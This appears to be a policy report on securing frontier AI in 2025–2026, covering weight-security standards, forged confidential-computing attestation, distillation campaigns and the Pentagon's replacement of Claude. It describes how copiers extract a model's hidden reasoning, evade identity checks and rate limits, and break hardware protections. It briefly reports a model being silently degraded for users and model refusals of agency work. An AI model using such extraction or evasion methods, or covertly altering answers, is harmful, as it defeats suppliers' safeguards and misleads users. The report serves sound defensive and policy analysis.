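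A private company also can't search intelligence records or conduct the same investigation as a government. Thiergart and colleagues call their system the strongest feasible private approximation of clearances and leave open whether it is strong enough for SL5. State privacy laws, including California's, may limit the monitoring too.

Thiergart considers the government clearance process too slow for AI companies, many of whose technical staff aren't US citizens. An agency that insisted on cleared citizens could lose the people who understand the model best. The draft leaves open how to screen non-citizens to an equivalent standard, so a laboratory can't yet use it to decide which of them may enter the secure rooms.

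### Checks on hardware

Someone who alters a chip at the factory may be able to bypass every lock and password around it. Under the standard, laboratories should record all their direct suppliers, apply security requirements to subcontractors and buy critical parts from more than one source where they can. Staff inspect important components before use, with methods such as X-rays and electrical tests. They also test a sample of AI chips to check that each rejects unsigned software and blocks the rest of the server from accessing its protected memory.

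Testing a sample of chips works well for finding a fault shared by every chip of a design, but poorly for finding a few that someone has altered. If 1 chip in 1,000 has been tampered with, a random sample of 100 will miss all the altered chips about 90 percent of the time. Testing every chip would be safer but slower, and some alterations might not show up in any test.

Laboratories can't fix weaknesses in a chip's design after buying it. They need to agree on security features with the manufacturer before it finalises the design, so the standard treats chips as an urgent purchase even though SL5 may be years away. Nevo's proposal could help because the government has been reluctant to share its anti-tamper technology. Similarly, the Pentagon's Trusted Foundry programme, which vets chip manufacturers, is open to private companies only when they work on government contracts.

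### Confidential computing and its failures

Confidential computing, which RAND included from SL4 up, runs a model in a trusted execution environment. The processor encrypts that environment's memory with keys that the server's operator never has. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how Nvidia extends this protection to AI chips and encrypts the links that carry data to and between them.

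Before sending the weights, a supplier also has to know that this protection is switched on. In a process called attestation, the hardware produces a signed report of the software it loaded, and the supplier checks the signature against the chip manufacturer's. The supplier could then put a closed model on an agency's hardware without trusting the agency's administrators, provided nobody can forge the report.

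Researchers have now forged such reports more than once, and the equipment has become cheap. Earlier work put the cost of one kind of physical attack at about $170,000. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) carried one out for less than $1,000. In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) built a device that someone can install in minutes, and SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* puts its cost at under $200. SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys* reports that two other recent attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, worked only on an older type of memory, while TEE.fail works on current servers.

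Some attacks don't require physical access to the machine. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* describes one that uses only software. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes a weakness in how a customer's connection is tied to the attestation report. Researchers tested seven ways of linking the two, and none prevented the attack.

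| Attack and date | Access needed | Result | Reply or remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **TEE.fail**, 2025 | Physical | Forged Intel reports and passed Nvidia's checks with the protection off; also extracted keys from a protected AMD system | Intel and AMD said physical attacks were outside what their products defend against |
| **Fabricked**, April 2026 | Control of the server's software | Read and changed protected memory on AMD servers; forged reports | AMD accepted the flaw and issued firmware updates |
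| **Diversion attack**, July 2026 | A compromised machine that can receive the redirected connection | A customer verified a genuine server but sent data to a malicious one | An internet standards group is adding formal verification to its work |
| **DDRop**, September 2026 | Brief physical access and control of the server's software | Took full control of protected systems on Intel servers and forged reports; had more limited effects on AMD | Intel and AMD gave the same answer as for TEE.fail |

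Intel told the TEE.fail researchers that it couldn't fix current processors with an update. *TEE Anchor* (2026) likewise concludes that the remedy is new hardware, but adds that guarded data centres resist physical attacks better because outsiders can't reach the machines. The chip makers' position is therefore reasonable for a cloud company that its customers trust, but much less reassuring for a supplier that wants protection from the people who run the building.

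An SL5 site would have guards, escorts and two-person access, so a physical attack would probably need at least two insiders. These controls make up for the weakness in confidential computing, and confidential computing can't replace them. An agency with ordinary server rooms shouldn't promise a supplier that encrypted memory will keep a model safe from the agency's own staff. Chuang and colleagues report that some users of confidential computing now also check that the hardware is in a known secure location. They suggest accepting only specific approved processors.

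The standard goes further and calls for AI chips that can shut out the rest of the server on their own and detect tampering with their circuits. Current chips don't meet this requirement. Nvidia's Blackwell relies on the server's main processor for part of its protection, so a forged Intel report could defeat Nvidia's checks too. Its authors don't know whether suitable chips will be available in time.

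### Protecting research insights

A rival may not need the weights if it can learn how the laboratory made them. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a second RAND study, considers how to protect the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. Between 2012 and 2023, such improvements halved the computing power needed for a given level of language model performance about every eight months. At that rate, a rival that gained a year's worth of insights could match a model's performance with about a third of the computing power it would otherwise need.

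These insights are in code, documents, chat messages and people's heads. They can be very short, so limits on outgoing data do little to keep them in. A page of notes takes about 5,000 bytes and would pass through the 1-megabit-per-second limit in 0.04 seconds. An employee could also remember an insight and repeat it at a conference.

The researchers listed 44 ways to obtain insights and defined five insight security levels (ISL1 to ISL5) for the same five classes of attacker as the first study. The experts they consulted thought that attacks through people and careless procedures were highly feasible even for amateurs. The main defence is to divide information so that fewer people know the whole method, with stricter divisions at each level from ISL2:

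- **ISL1 and ISL2** consist mostly of good security practice that many frontier developers may already follow.
- **ISL3** adds formal labels for sensitive information, insider-threat programmes, separated networks and checks on suppliers. RAND thinks companies can probably start on this now.
- **ISL4 and ISL5** call for measures such as shielded facilities, government-standard vetting and limits on researchers' travel and communication.

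The upper levels would probably reduce productivity more than the equivalent protection for weights, because researchers can do much of their work without touching the weight file but not without discussing ideas. Thiergart thought the strict division of information in most US government insider programmes would burden AI companies too much to be workable. Neither she nor RAND estimated how much research would slow down, and the SL5 standard gives no figure either, so a laboratory can't yet weigh the slowdown against the risk.

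RAND lets a laboratory choose different security levels for weights and insights, for example strong protection for weights and ISL2 for insights. This makes it easier to place models with government, because an agency that runs a closed model needs a copy of the weights but not the supplier's research notes, which can stay with the supplier. However, someone who has the weights can work out some of the techniques behind them.

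### Whether private laboratories need military-grade protection

In *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, Arnold (2025) argued that the government should treat the most dangerous models like nuclear facilities. He proposed government-audited data centres, federal vetting of staff and a new classification system that would make these models and the methods for building them state secrets. Low-risk models would remain unregulated. He thought a company couldn't be expected to defend itself against a foreign intelligence service. He also thought the transparency rules that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed wouldn't stop spies.

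Opponents of heavy regulation reply that companies already have good reasons to protect expensive models, and that government rules would slow down the innovation that keeps the United States ahead. Companies do have a reason to stop ordinary theft, but Nevo gives two reasons why they may not pay for all the protection the country might want. A backdoor that a foreign state plants for use in wartime doesn't reduce the company's peacetime profits. And a company that spends heavily on security may fall behind competitors that don't. He noted that Google DeepMind, at the time, planned only SL2 protection for models that could greatly increase someone's ability to cause mass casualties.

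Another objection is that if open models match closed ones within three to seven months, a government could spend billions to delay a rival by less than a year. This objection is weaker for unreleased models. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* describes these as the main risk, because they are ahead of anything public and may help build their successors. Thiergart adds that security would still matter if China caught up, since each side would then have more reason to sabotage the other's work.

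Much of the disagreement is over which models the rules would cover. Arnold's system makes the most sense for a few unreleased models that only a laboratory's own researchers use. If it covered a model that agencies already relied on, every user might need a clearance and every site an inspection. Although the threshold for coverage would determine most of the cost, he left it to a task force of laboratory executives, scientists and security officials.

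The Cipher Brief prefers voluntary guidelines, quick warnings about foreign threats and one federal agency to coordinate help for the industry. These steps would cost laboratories less and could begin sooner, but they would not fix the incentive problem, because a company could read the warnings and still decide that SL3 was enough. Nevo's approach of building the secure sites first has an advantage over both, because the government can start before anyone decides whether companies must use them.

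### What defence law requires

Section 1513 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025, requires the Pentagon to develop a framework of cybersecurity and physical security standards for the AI it buys. The framework must address insider risks, supply chain risks, tampering and theft. Section 1512 requires a department-wide policy on AI security that covers threats such as altered models, leaked data and malicious prompts.

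These sections give the Pentagon a legal basis for including measures like those in the SL5 standard in its contracts, but let it decide how strict to be. The Advanced AI Security Readiness Act, a bill Arnold supported in 2025, would instead have the NSA write a security "playbook" for highly sensitive AI systems.

Contract terms apply only to companies that want the contract, so if the Pentagon asks for too much, a supplier may decide the sale isn't worth rebuilding its data centres.

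## 2025 to 2026: copying a model by querying it

Guards, metal shielding and limits on outgoing data protect a model's weights, but they do much less to protect its abilities, because a useful model has to send out answers and a rival can train another model on them. Anthropic counts a copying attack as successful if it collects roughly 10,000 transcripts and makes another model measurably better in areas such as coding, cyber offence or biology, according to ai.rud.is (2026). If each transcript contained 10,000 tokens, a connection limited to 1 megabit per second could carry all of them in under an hour, whereas copying a terabyte of weights would take 93 days.

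### Teacher and student

Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. The copier writes prompts that cover a skill, sends them to the teacher and stores the replies. In supervised fine-tuning, the student then learns to predict those replies token by token. For a prompt *x* and a reply made of tokens *y₁, y₂, …*, training reduces the loss

*L = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)*

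where *p* is the probability the student gives to the token the teacher actually wrote.

A copier can also collect the teacher's reasoning, records of how it uses tools, and its judgements of other answers. Those judgements can serve as scores in reinforcement learning, in which a model makes its own attempts at a task and is trained to favour the ones that score well. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), accounts that the company traced to DeepSeek had Anthropic's model Claude grade answers for this purpose.

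*DistillGuard* (2026), a paper on testing defences, describes copying attacks that need a few thousand queries and cost tens of dollars. But Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* argues that the gains from distillation are uneven. A developer with no training process of its own for a skill can improve quickly with a little of the best model's data. Most distillation is more routine, using a model to clean and refine data the developer already has. A Reuters investigation in The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* adds that distillation can preserve selected skills in a smaller model but can't reproduce a leading model's full capabilities or remove the need for advanced computing power.

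General reasoning may transfer more widely. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that distillation can help a student model gain dangerous biological or cyber abilities even when the exchanges it trains on contain little about those subjects.

OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, from November 2026, tests how much a student model gains from a teacher model's hidden reasoning. OpenAI trained identical students on a teacher's coding and defensive cybersecurity work. One student was given the final answers, reasoning summaries and tool use that users normally see. The other was given the exact reasoning, and it usually did better on cyber benchmarks after supervised fine-tuning. After further reinforcement learning, it was ahead only with the largest amount of computing power tested and behind with smaller amounts, as OKdiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan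 copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* reports. Hiding a model's reasoning may therefore do little to hold back a rival that can do its own reinforcement learning.

### The disclosures of 2025 and 2026

OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distillation in 2025, after the success of R1, according to Semafor's *Anthropic accuses Chinese firms of distillation attacks* (2026). Anthropic published a much more detailed accusation in February 2026, saying that three Chinese developers had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. In September it reported new campaigns by seven developers. The table gives Anthropic's own counts.

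| Developer | February 2026 report | September 2026 report |
|---|---|---|
| **Alibaba** | Not named | Over 151 million, May to July |
| **Moonshot AI** | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| **MiniMax** | Over 13 million | No count; ran its own resale service through a shell company |
| **DeepSeek** | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days |
| **Zhipu (Z.ai)** | Not named | Over 3.4 million in 17 days |
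| **Xiaomi** | Not named | Over 400,000 in 20 days |
| **SenseTime** | Not named | No count; bought transcripts from data vendors |

The counts don't show how much training data each company obtained. Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude and passed off its answers as their own models' work. Moonshot saved at least some of these exchanges for training.

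The forwarding also exposed government secrets. Anthropic says that DeepSeek sent it a user's requests containing live credentials for a Russian government database, and that the user was working with data from an agency tied to the defence ministry. An agency that uses a supplier's hosted model has to trust that its questions go only where the supplier says they do.

### What outsiders could confirm

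Anthropic attributed the campaigns using internet addresses, account metadata and, in some cases, information from other companies. The company has an interest in the conclusion because it supports limits on chip exports to China and argues that distillation strengthens the case for them. Its head of threat intelligence, Jacob Klein, called the Chinese developers' gains "meaningful" in Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts*, but the company could not say precisely how large they were.

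OpenAI separately linked people associated with Moonshot to a campaign in July 2026 that sought its models' hidden reasoning. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* reports that the company logged 16,000 extraction requests from over 4,000 users during two days of heavy activity. OpenAI gave no success rate and wasn't sure that a single actor was behind the requests. That month, Moonshot denied having created Kimi K3 through distillation. Independent researchers had meanwhile recovered hidden reasoning from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models, which confirmed that the weakness was real but not who had exploited it.

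The best outside evidence comes from Reuters, which reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents. The documents show researchers and companies training Chinese models on the output of American ones, with encouragement from Beijing. The review establishes that the practice is common, but it does not confirm Anthropic's counts or show that the Chinese models depend on this training.

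The US government made that stronger claim in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026). The September advisory names six companies, says the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns, and calls distillation the core of the companies' development strategy. Some of its details are inconsistent. It lists GPT-5 among the models DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, seven months after R1 came out. Later versions of V3 could explain why GPT-5 is on the list, but they would not explain the dates.

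### Washington's response

On 23 April 2026, in a memorandum called NSTM-4, the White House science office accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of "industrial-scale campaigns" to copy AI models. The office promised to share information with companies and coordinate defences, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. A day earlier, a House committee had advanced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which would require a public list of those responsible and authorise sanctions. In June, NSPM-11 added a clause on malicious distillation.

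The US government was slower to impose penalties. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) cites a Reuters report that the government planned to put more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, on a trade blacklist in June but held back to avoid escalating tensions with Beijing. In July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions would be "on the table" for covert distillation that amounted to theft of intellectual property. Chinese officials told American officials that distillation was a standard technique. They said they were open to acting on actual theft but made no firm commitments, according to Reuters.

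It is unclear when distillation becomes theft. LawAI, a legal research institute, points out that a trade secret must be secret, but anyone with an account can get a model's ordinary answers. It thinks the case would be different if copiers obtained the model's full hidden reasoning, which Anthropic now alleges.

### Identity checks and rate limits

Anthropic bars users in China and, since September 2025, companies anywhere that are more than 50 percent owned by firms from China or other unsupported countries. An executive put the lost revenue in the "low hundreds of millions of dollars", according to CNA's *AI giant Anthropic expands restrictions on Chinese entities*. But Uren describes a grey market that gets around such bans with foreign phone numbers and forged documents. If a check must be done in person, agents recruit real people in low-income countries. Ordinary students and programmers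 also use this market, so it would exist even without distillation.

Spreading requests across many accounts defeats most rate limits. The campaigns Anthropic disclosed in February averaged about 670 exchanges per account, which a programmer could reach in a few weeks of normal work. Alibaba's campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, an average of up to about 850 per account. With a daily limit of 100 per account, it would have needed about 30,000 accounts to keep up that pace. One resale network already ran more than 20,000. The same limit would also stop many honest developers from working.

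### Detecting a campaign

A single distillation query looks like an ordinary one, so suppliers search for patterns, such as tens of thousands of similar prompts from coordinated accounts. In October 2026 Anthropic said copiers had extracted 90 to 99 percent less reasoning because of new safeguards, with a false alarm rate below 0.1 percent, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. If the false alarm rate applies to each request, the safeguards could wrongly flag up to 1,000 in every million honest requests. No outsider has published a check of either figure.

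Detection also can't catch a developer that buys transcripts of other people's conversations with a model, as SenseTime did, because those people weren't running a campaign to copy it.

A supplier that improves its defences may send copiers elsewhere. Anthropic says Zhipu gave up on copying the cyber skills of Anthropic's Fable model and switched to the older Opus 4.6 and a competitor's model because it judged their safeguards weaker. The difficulty of copying a skill that several suppliers offer therefore depends on the least protected model that has it.

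### Hiding or altering what the model returns

Suppliers can return a summary of the model's reasoning and keep the full version encrypted. Copiers have got around this by giving the encrypted reasoning back to a model in a new conversation and asking it to write out the contents. In OpenAI's own tests, automated attacks on reasoning from an earlier request succeeded 54 percent of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2 percent against GPT-6.2 Astra. For reasoning in the current request, Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* reports that the success rate fell from 22.9 to 0.9 percent.

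These are large improvements, but an average success rate can understate the risk because a copier can repeat whichever technique works. One developer tried more than 12,000 different methods of extracting Claude's reasoning, one per request, then ran a larger attack using the few that succeeded.

The restrictions also affect honest developers. If a developer edits an earlier message in a conversation, OpenAI's newest models discard the reasoning that followed it, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 公布反蒸馏防护进展*. This makes it harder to correct a mistake or shorten a long conversation without losing the model's progress.

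A supplier can also change the text so that it teaches a student model less. Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, had a language model rewrite the teacher model's reasoning. This made the reasoning much less useful for training, while the teacher's performance held steady or improved. They could also plant a watermark that showed up in the student, with almost no false alarms. A watermark helps prove copying afterwards but doesn't prevent it. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) points out that researchers had tested such defences only against a copier who sends each prompt once and trains on whatever comes back. A determined copier would choose its queries more carefully and clean up the answers.

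The NSA, CISA and FBI advisory recommends "subtly" altering responses to suspected copiers. This could be worse for an agency than a refusal, because staff who trigger the defence by accident would get poorer answers without knowing it. Anthropic used a similar hidden measure that made Fable less effective at some AI research requests without telling the user. In June 2026, after an outcry, it apologised and made the restriction visible (Willison, 2026).

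### A public service and an enclave

False accounts are little use on a classified network, where the agency knows every user. Anthropic has detected no distillation attempts against Mythos 5, which is available only by invitation, though it may have missed some. But according to ai.rud.is, Mythos 5 is the public Fable 5 with the same weights and fewer safeguards. Someone trying to copy the model can therefore query those weights through Fable, as far as Fable's safeguards allow. The NSA, CISA and FBI say Moonshot used a significant amount of Fable 5 data to train Kimi K3.

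If an agency's enclave runs a model that the public can also query, strict limits on staff queries do little to prevent copying. Such limits are more useful for an unreleased model or one the agency has adapted using secret records.

An insider in an enclave could more easily copy the log of questions and answers than query the model. If 1,000 employees each ask 20 questions a day, the log gains 20,000 transcripts daily, twice the number in Anthropic's definition of a successful attack. The agency needs logs to investigate leaks and corrupted answers, so it should guard them as closely as the model. The agency may also have to monitor queries for signs of copying, because the supplier can't see the enclave's network. Even on connected services, OpenAI still had work to do in September to give models hosted by its partners the same protections as its own products.

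### Distillation as adaptation

An agency can use the same technique to make a smaller or more specialised model. For example, an agency with a large closed model on a secret network may need a small one that sorts maintenance reports on a laptop. It could run several thousand reports through the large model, have technicians correct the answers, and train a small open-weight model on the corrected answers. The small model costs less to run and works without a connection but, like any model trained on secret records, needs the same protection as the records themselves.

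A supplier's terms may not allow an agency to train its own model on the supplier's outputs. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* reports that OpenAI's services agreement generally prohibits customers from using outputs to develop models that compete with its products, with some exceptions. A tool that only sorts maintenance reports is unlikely to compete with ChatGPT, but a general assistant that one agency trains on OpenAI's answers and shares with twenty others might, especially if those agencies then stop paying for OpenAI's models. The agency should therefore get written permission both to train the model and to share it.

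An agency that uses a connected service should also tell the supplier before it starts, because Anthropic's detectors look for thousands of similar prompts aimed at one narrow skill. *Answer-then-Edit* (2026) proposes giving authorised users the original reasoning and everyone else an edited version that is harder to learn from. An authorised agency could train a better student model, but it would then hold the material copiers most want.

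## February to October 2026: the Pentagon replaces its main AI supplier

Secure sites and defences against distillation protect a model's confidentiality, but in 2026 the Pentagon had a problem with availability. It relied on Anthropic's Claude for classified work, fell out with the company over two contract terms and then banned it. Removing Claude took more than seven months, and the military was using it in a war with Iran for much of that time.

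### How the Pentagon came to depend on Claude

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude in 2024. In March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a version for national security customers. According to undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a Pentagon agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months before granting it a top-secret facility clearance. In July 2025 the company won a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

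The Pentagon reached Claude through other companies' platforms. The most important was Maven Smart System, which Palantir operates and the Pentagon uses to organise intelligence and other data. In February 2026 The Decoder's *Pentagon pushes AI companies to deploy unrestricted models on classified military networks* described Claude as the only chatbot available on classified networks through third-party providers. Microsoft already had approval to offer OpenAI's models in its secret and top-secret clouds, but Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, later called it a mistake that the department had been "solely reliant on one model", as Vincent reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026).

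### The dispute over two restrictions

Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon were looser than those for the public. They allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence, but banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack people without human control. These bans existed only in the contract, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them.

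In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform for unclassified work. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include a similar clause. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two.

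Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Michael that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. He also argued that lawmakers had written the surveillance laws before AI changed what a government could learn about its citizens. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it preferred one.

Hegseth called these concerns "understandable" when he met Amodei on 24 February, but said that other suppliers would never hold a veto over the department. Thayer, of the America First Policy Institute, a Trump-aligned think tank, similarly argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that a military can't operate with confidence if a critical supplier reserves control over lawful uses of its technology.

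Michael gave a more practical reason in a television interview that November, quoted in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Many of the Pentagon's suppliers develop weapons, he said, so a model they can't use for weapons development or battlefield management is a risk to the supply chain. His examples cover more than the two restrictions Anthropic was defending when the talks broke down, because weapons development includes designing weapons that a person will fire.

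Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February to agree to provide Claude without restrictions. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to force it to comply. Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth gave the Pentagon six months to phase it out. On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two separate laws. The government normally reserves this label for companies tied to foreign adversaries.

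### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic challenged the two designations in different courts. In the California case, the government dropped its earlier claim that Anthropic had a back door into Claude, and Judge Rita Lin found it undisputed that the company had no such access. The government also conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are opaque.

The government's remaining argument was that it couldn't trust a company that had criticised it so openly. On 27 August Lin ruled that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. She noted that Hegseth had proposed treating the company as essential to national security only days before he called it a threat, and that the Pentagon had kept pursuing a contract with it afterwards.

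The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, heard the challenge to the other designation. In April it refused to suspend the designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges gave less weight to one company's financial losses than to the danger of courts managing military AI purchases during a war. On 25 September the court upheld the designation two to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains how the laws behind the two designations differ.

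| | California district court | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| **Law** | Section 3252 of Title 10, on military procurement | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA) |
| **Whose interference counts as a risk** | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| **Why the Pentagon acted, according to the court** | To punish Anthropic's public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| **Result** | The designation and the wider bans were unlawful | The Pentagon may exclude Anthropic from its systems and contracts |

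The appeals court relied partly on two pieces of evidence, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had said that a potential military operation would break its terms. The court found it reasonable for the Pentagon to fear that people could die if Claude refused to cooperate during an operation.

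The refusals are weak evidence about Claude Gov, because they appear to be the ones at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, when the agency was using the ordinary commercial model. Anthropic worked with the government to resolve them. But the judges only had to decide whether Hegseth's conclusion was reasonable, and they gave him the benefit of the doubt because national security was at stake. The dissenting judge thought FASCSA, too, required malicious intent.

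The ruling could affect any AI supplier. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the judges considered it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory provide updates, which is true of every company that sells the Pentagon a closed model. The law firm asks whether a cloud provider that threatens to cut off service over an unpaid bill would also count as a supply chain risk.

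MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that seventeen former national security officials asked the court to reconsider. They argued that the Pentagon had decided first and found its reasons later, and that developers would now hesitate to set safeguards the Pentagon might dislike. The Pentagon's strongest reply is that it needs to know in advance which tasks a model will do. That is a good reason to buy from someone else, which Lin agreed it was free to do, but a weaker reason to stop contractors from using Claude in work that the two restrictions would never affect.

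On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the administration opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek (2026) in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. The request was still pending two days later, when Morse (2026) thought the full court would probably grant it, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* Meanwhile, both rulings stand, so the Pentagon can exclude Claude from its own systems and contracts but can't enforce the broader ban that Lin struck down.

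### Eight companies for the classified networks

On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements to put other companies' AI on its secret and top-secret networks. The current version of the War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists eight companies: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Some news reports count seven because the Pentagon added Oracle a few hours after its first press release. The Straits Times' *Pentagon reaches agreements with 7 leading AI companies* (2026) is based on that first release.

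Eight agreements didn't mean eight signed contracts or eight working models. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some companies were still finalising the details, and the announcements gave no prices or dates of availability. The companies also bring different things:

- **Closed models** come from OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, which now includes xAI, the developer of Grok.
- **Open-weight models** come from Nvidia, whose Nemotron models are for agents that carry out tasks in several steps. Reflection is developing open models too but had not released one when it joined, according to TechSpot.
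- **Cloud computing** comes from Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle, although TechSpot notes that they build models as well.

Nvidia's models best protect the Pentagon from a supplier that changes its mind, because the Pentagon can keep and modify the weights. Reflection added no immediate protection because its model doesn't exist yet.

The agreements allow "lawful operational use", the principle Anthropic had rejected. TechSpot reports that several of the companies have nonetheless said nobody will use their technology for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. The Pentagon has said such uses would be illegal anyway. Both sides could therefore sign without settling who decides what is lawful, and the same dispute could start again if a company and the Pentagon later disagree about an operation.

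### Faster onboarding

The Indian Express reports that after the break with Anthropic, newer AI suppliers said the military had cut the time needed to bring them onto secret and top-secret networks from 18 months or more to less than three months. The suppliers didn't say which checks the Pentagon had shortened, and the Pentagon didn't mention the change in its announcement of the agreements, so it is unclear whether reviewers worked faster or checked less.

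The Pentagon could have saved much of this time without any loss of security. If a model runs in a cloud region that the Pentagon has already approved, reviewers don't need to reinspect the buildings and networks. They can also vet the company while engineers test its software.

But the old figure of 18 months matches the time the Pentagon took to vet Anthropic for its facility clearance. In that process, the Pentagon checks whether a company can be trusted with secrets, not how well its model works. If it saved time by shortening this vetting, it may know less about the owners and employees of its new suppliers. That would be a poor way to save time, because RAND considered bribed or planted insiders a serious threat to model weights.

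OpenAI's experience on the unclassified network suggests that some approvals take longer than three months. The company signed an agreement for GenAI.mil in February, but staff could not use ChatGPT there until 31 August, more than six months later, even though the network carries less sensitive data. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) reports that the launch followed months of security testing.

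### ChatGPT and Grok join GenAI.mil

The Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, its generative AI portal, in December 2025 with Google's Gemini, and planned to offer the portal to more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors. Over 1.3 million had used it by May 2026. The Pentagon had expected to add Claude, but the dispute ended that plan. Vincent (2026) reports in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* that it added ChatGPT and Grok in August, both cleared for IL5, the highest level for unclassified data.

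DefenseScoop calls the new models "military-tuned". This could mean that the supplier trained them further, made them less likely to refuse military tasks or simply built a different interface. The Pentagon's announcement of ChatGPT Mil mostly describes features, such as file storage and custom assistants for planning, logistics and administration. Fewer refusals would also matter, as the disease control agency found when its commercial version of Claude turned down some requests.

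One official told Vincent that staff must now run every product through AI before bringing it to a meeting. Another, who pays for Claude at home, said it takes 20 minutes there to do what takes four hours on government systems. The second official also complained that GenAI.mil didn't let other software call the models, connect to email or let users build agents. But the Pentagon had counted hundreds of thousands of agents on the platform by May, so the last complaint may reflect what that official was allowed to do.

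The 20 minutes and four hours are one person's estimate, but adding a model to an approved website is much easier than connecting it to the files and software people work with. Each connection also raises the risk of leaks and hijacking, so the Pentagon can't close this gap just by copying the commercial product.

### Moving off Claude

By June, more than three months into the phase-out, the Pentagon was testing OpenAI, Google and xAI models as replacements, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). The six-month phase-out period ended in late August with the work unfinished. On 10 September Michael said that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved to other models and that Maven had switched "months ago". On 5 October the Pentagon said it had stopped using Anthropic's products.

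A BBC report that day, republished by MyJoyOnline as *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, contradicts part of this account. Several people familiar with the matter said that Claude was part of Maven and that the Pentagon had still been using Claude the previous week, including in operations against Iran. Michael may have meant that Palantir had moved its main functions while some users kept the old model, but the public evidence doesn't settle this.

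Even the October statement may be too broad. When an interviewer asked Michael in November whether the Pentagon was using Claude at all, he ruled out "war activities", supply chain work and the tasks Anthropic refuses to do. He did not rule out other uses, such as the cyber work for which the National Security Agency had reportedly been using Anthropic's Mythos model.

Accounts differ on whether the replacements are better than Claude. Pentagon staff, former officials and contractors told Reuters in the spring that they considered Claude better than the alternatives. Michael said in September that Maven users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok much faster than either. Michael had a reason to defend the change, and staff may have preferred Claude because they already knew it. Neither side has published a test comparing the models on military work.

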